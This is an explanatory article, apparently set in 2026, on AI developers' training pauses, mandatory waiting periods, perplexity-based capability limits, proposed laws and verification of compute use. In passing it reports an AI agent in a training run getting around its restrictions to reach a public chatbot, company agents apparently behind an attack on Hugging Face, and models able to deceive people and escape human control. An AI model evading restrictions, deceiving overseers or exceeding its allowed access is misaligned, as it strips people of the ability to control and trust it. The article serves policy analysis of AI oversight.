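In 2026, nobody had the power to halt all AI developers at once, so each company had to decide for itself whether to slow down, knowing that its rivals might not. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic see this as a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies held back a little anyway, then proposed rules for the whole industry.

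### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, it attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that the company classes as critical. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI began to release Astra six days after restarting the large run.

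A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It also dropped plans to release Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after the pause became public.

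Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and postponed the full internal use of one model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

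Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" for a race this close. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up about half the lead. The loss may be smaller, because researchers can keep improving a model's design until the training run begins. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though they could have risen for other reasons.

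Rivals kept releasing models during the weeks when Anthropic had planned to start training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and a day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model of the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits and cited its September pause as an example of how caution hurts a company that acts alone.

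### How a waiting period works

Anthropic's most unusual step was to stop using each new model that advances the frontier in research on future models for the first 14 days after training, although it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

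The upper half of the table shows the effect on a developer that needs 120 days to produce each new generation of its AI and does no work on the next generation during the wait. The lower half shows the same developer after AI has cut the 120 days to ten. The 75-day wait is the middle of Amodei's range.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow loop:** days per generation | 120 | 134 | 195 |
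| Generations per year | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| **Fast loop:** days per generation | 10 | 24 | 85 |
| Generations per year | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

The 14-day wait reduces the slow loop's pace by about 10% and the fast loop's by 58%. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect when progress is fastest, so nobody has to predict when progress will accelerate. In this model, a developer that has to wait 75 days can never produce more than about five generations a year, however good its AI becomes.

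Five generations a year would still be faster than today's pace in the example. Even with the long wait, a developer whose loop shrank from 120 days to ten would need 85 days per generation, which is about 40% faster than before. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026).

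The calculation also leaves out the older model, which the developer can keep using during the wait. Suppose the older model could build the next generation in 20 days and the newer one in 10. During a 14-day wait, the older model does 70% of the work. The newer model then does the rest in three days, for a total of 17 days instead of 24. With a 75-day wait, the older model finishes in 20 days, 55 days before the developer is allowed to use the newer one.

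Research therefore continues during a wait, but at the older model's speed, which delays the feedback from each improvement to the next. In Burtsev's example of a six-month delay, adding 75 days would raise the minimum time for a gain to double from ten months to about 14.

The table also treats all generations as the same size, but a developer that has to wait after each one could make fewer, larger jumps. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a developer could try to stay below that threshold by making a series of small improvements. The exemption for safety work is another weakness, because a method that finds errors in a model's reasoning can also make the model more capable.

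The wait is meant to give people time to study the new model before it helps build another. Two weeks is a short time for this. METR needed 11 weeks, about as long as the 75-day wait, to assess the pace of Anthropic's research.

### Limits on capability

A waiting period regulates the use of a model that already exists. Other proposals would stop developers from building models above a certain level of capability until they can control them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" in this sense, to mean controlling when AI above a given level appears in a country or in the world. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses the word more loosely to mean choosing how fast development goes, and complains that nobody has settled how to do that.

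Any such limit needs a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The tester then looks at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these were 50%, 25% and 50% for three tokens in a row, then:

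perplexity = (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 2.52

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.92 in this example if the logarithm is natural.

Small drops in score on this scale have come with large gains in what OpenAI's models can do. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics. One model at about 0.76 began to answer mathematical questions that had been open for years. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, so a limit at any particular number would partly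 be a guess.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they cross it, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could find many improvements to pretraining in quick succession, faster than it can improve the methods for monitoring AI. He attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. He therefore intends the limit to apply whether people or AI do the research.

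A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which developers could evade by using better algorithms. But perplexity can be a badly misleading measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came after pretraining, when OpenAI taught its models to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of it, and would give developers a reason to seek future gains from training after pretraining.

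Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. If the first has a score of 1.0, the second has 0.8, because the same total error is spread over more tokens. Measuring the error per character would remove this problem, but the choice of text would still matter, since a model trained on a lot of computer code will predict code better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A common test would probably need an independent body to keep the text secret so that developers could not train their models on it.

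Altman and Brockman adopted the idea a week later to measure their proposed limits on superintelligence. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. They argue that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Under their proposal, a model could therefore pass every test of good behaviour and still be over the limit.

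Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. A company would ask these questions before slowing down in the hope that its rivals would do the same.

### Proposals for laws

Amodei answers more of these questions, because he wants Congress to act. His law would cover only frontier companies and has five parts:

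- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a model's safety and security when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do at some banks.
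- **A speed limit.** This is the wait of 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety.

The last part resembles Pachocki's limit, except that a regulator would enforce it. Amodei doesn't name thresholds either, and he prefers testing capabilities to capping computing power. He would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

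Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. A developer can write a risk report that meets the legal requirements but reveals little. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets. METR faced the same conflict with its redacted report on Anthropic.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive regulations. The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban, because inspectors can look for large training runs. Enforcing the ban would require someone to define superintelligence and test for it, and a test could only identify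 a superintelligent model after it had been built.

California may act before Congress. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency and place independent evaluators in every major AI company. The state could also cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. This cap would slow self-improvement more directly than a waiting period, since it limits how much work AI can do at any time. None of this was law in early December. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through.

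| Proposal | Who would enforce it | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Federal regulators | Audits and evaluators inside the companies |
| Pachocki's common limit | The developers themselves | Published perplexity scores and other tests |
| Altman and Brockman's standards | Left open | Left open |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The federal government | Checks for large training runs, and tests for superintelligence |
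| California's plan | The state government | Evaluators and records of computing use |

Wiblin thinks companies could not move their researchers out of California quickly enough to escape a state law, though he expects court challenges. Supporters of a strict federal law would have to overcome a presidential veto, and he does not think they have the votes in Congress yet.

Companies could agree among themselves sooner than governments could, but an agreement between competitors to hold back a product may be illegal. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from colluding, as the pricing software at German petrol stations may have learned to do. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because of competition law.

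### What inspectors could see

Satellites can find a large data centre under construction from its size, cooling equipment and power lines, and sales records can show roughly how many advanced chips went into it. Neither shows whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Outsiders could not have confirmed Anthropic's delay this way, because the company could have used the same chips for other work while it waited.

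Inspectors with access to the chips could learn more. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random, then repeat small parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the log. They would not need to examine every chip. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a check of 300 random chips would find at least one of them with a probability of:

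1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are. Smuggled chips, or chips in a secret military site, would never be in the sample. Better algorithms would also force inspectors to look for smaller and smaller runs. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 9,000 chips today will take 1,000 in two years, so a limit on the size of training runs would have to keep falling. Much recent progress has also come from training done after pretraining, so inspectors who watched only the largest pretraining runs would miss some of it.

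A waiting period is even harder to check from a distance, because a researcher can breach it without a large training run, just by giving the new model a forbidden task. Evaluators inside the company could compare the dates in its usage logs with the date training ended, but they would also have to judge whether a project described as safety work really was. This seems feasible within one country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving the other's inspectors as much access as an employee has, since that access would also be ideal for spying.

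### Agreements between governments and companies

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. No Chinese developer signed it. The accord covers each company's internal controls, outside auditor and board committee. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Altman has suggested that discussions about perplexity could contribute to the safety standards that the companies promised to develop under it. The signatories could therefore use the accord to negotiate a limit, but a company that broke the limit would risk little more than embarrassment.

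The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In a statement the following day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the talks committed either country to slowing AI development.

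An incident channel can still make a race less dangerous. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. But someone must first find out whose agents they are, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find out that its own agents were probably responsible. The Chinese government might also doubt the explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing.

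The United Kingdom has proposed an international compact, which could bring in more governments. Like other international agreements, it would rely on each government to enforce the terms on its own companies. It would do little to slow frontier AI development without the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

### Who gains from a slowdown

The most common objection to a pause is that it helps whoever is least careful. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and fewer advances to steal. This is somewhat persuasive, since Chinese developers seem to close much of the gap by copying. It applies much less to American rivals such as Google, which can advance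 on their own, so restraint among American companies depends on a rule that covers them all.

The length of a slowdown also matters. Six weeks is a small part of the United States' lead over China of six to 12 months. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would allow safety research to reduce the danger greatly, and that is at least as long as the whole lead. The United States could not take that much time and stay ahead unless China also slowed down, by agreement or because it had less to copy. Amodei would therefore combine pacing with tighter controls on chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Those controls might lengthen the lead, but they could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

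Supporters of pacing also have to explain how developers would use the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. Today's models can deceive people and act as agents, so there is much more to study.

Another objection is that rules would protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, argues that a law written for companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also thinks Amodei doesn't explain how to keep regulators in check. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection, but a company would lose the exemption just as it began to challenge the leaders.

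A capability limit could help competitors that are behind, although the costs of audits and security would favour large companies. The leader would reach the limit first and have to stop, while the others could keep improving until they caught up. This may give leaders a reason to resist any limit set close to the capabilities of their current models.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a different worry, that regulators who judge models one at a time would end up approving dangerous ones because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. A fixed waiting period is less exposed to this problem because it applies no matter how safe a model appears.

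Critics also see the calls for restraint as marketing, because a warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thinks Altman's fears read like satire because he heads a company that could slow down by itself. Some restraint may also be convenient for OpenAI. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with staff in September, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

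Some of what the companies have done can't be explained as marketing. OpenAI gave up a planned release and postponed its stock market listing until 2027, and the scores it published show competitors where it stands. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. When the heads of the leading companies called for restraint in September, AI stocks fell.

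Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei now says that passing his five principles will be one of his main priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.
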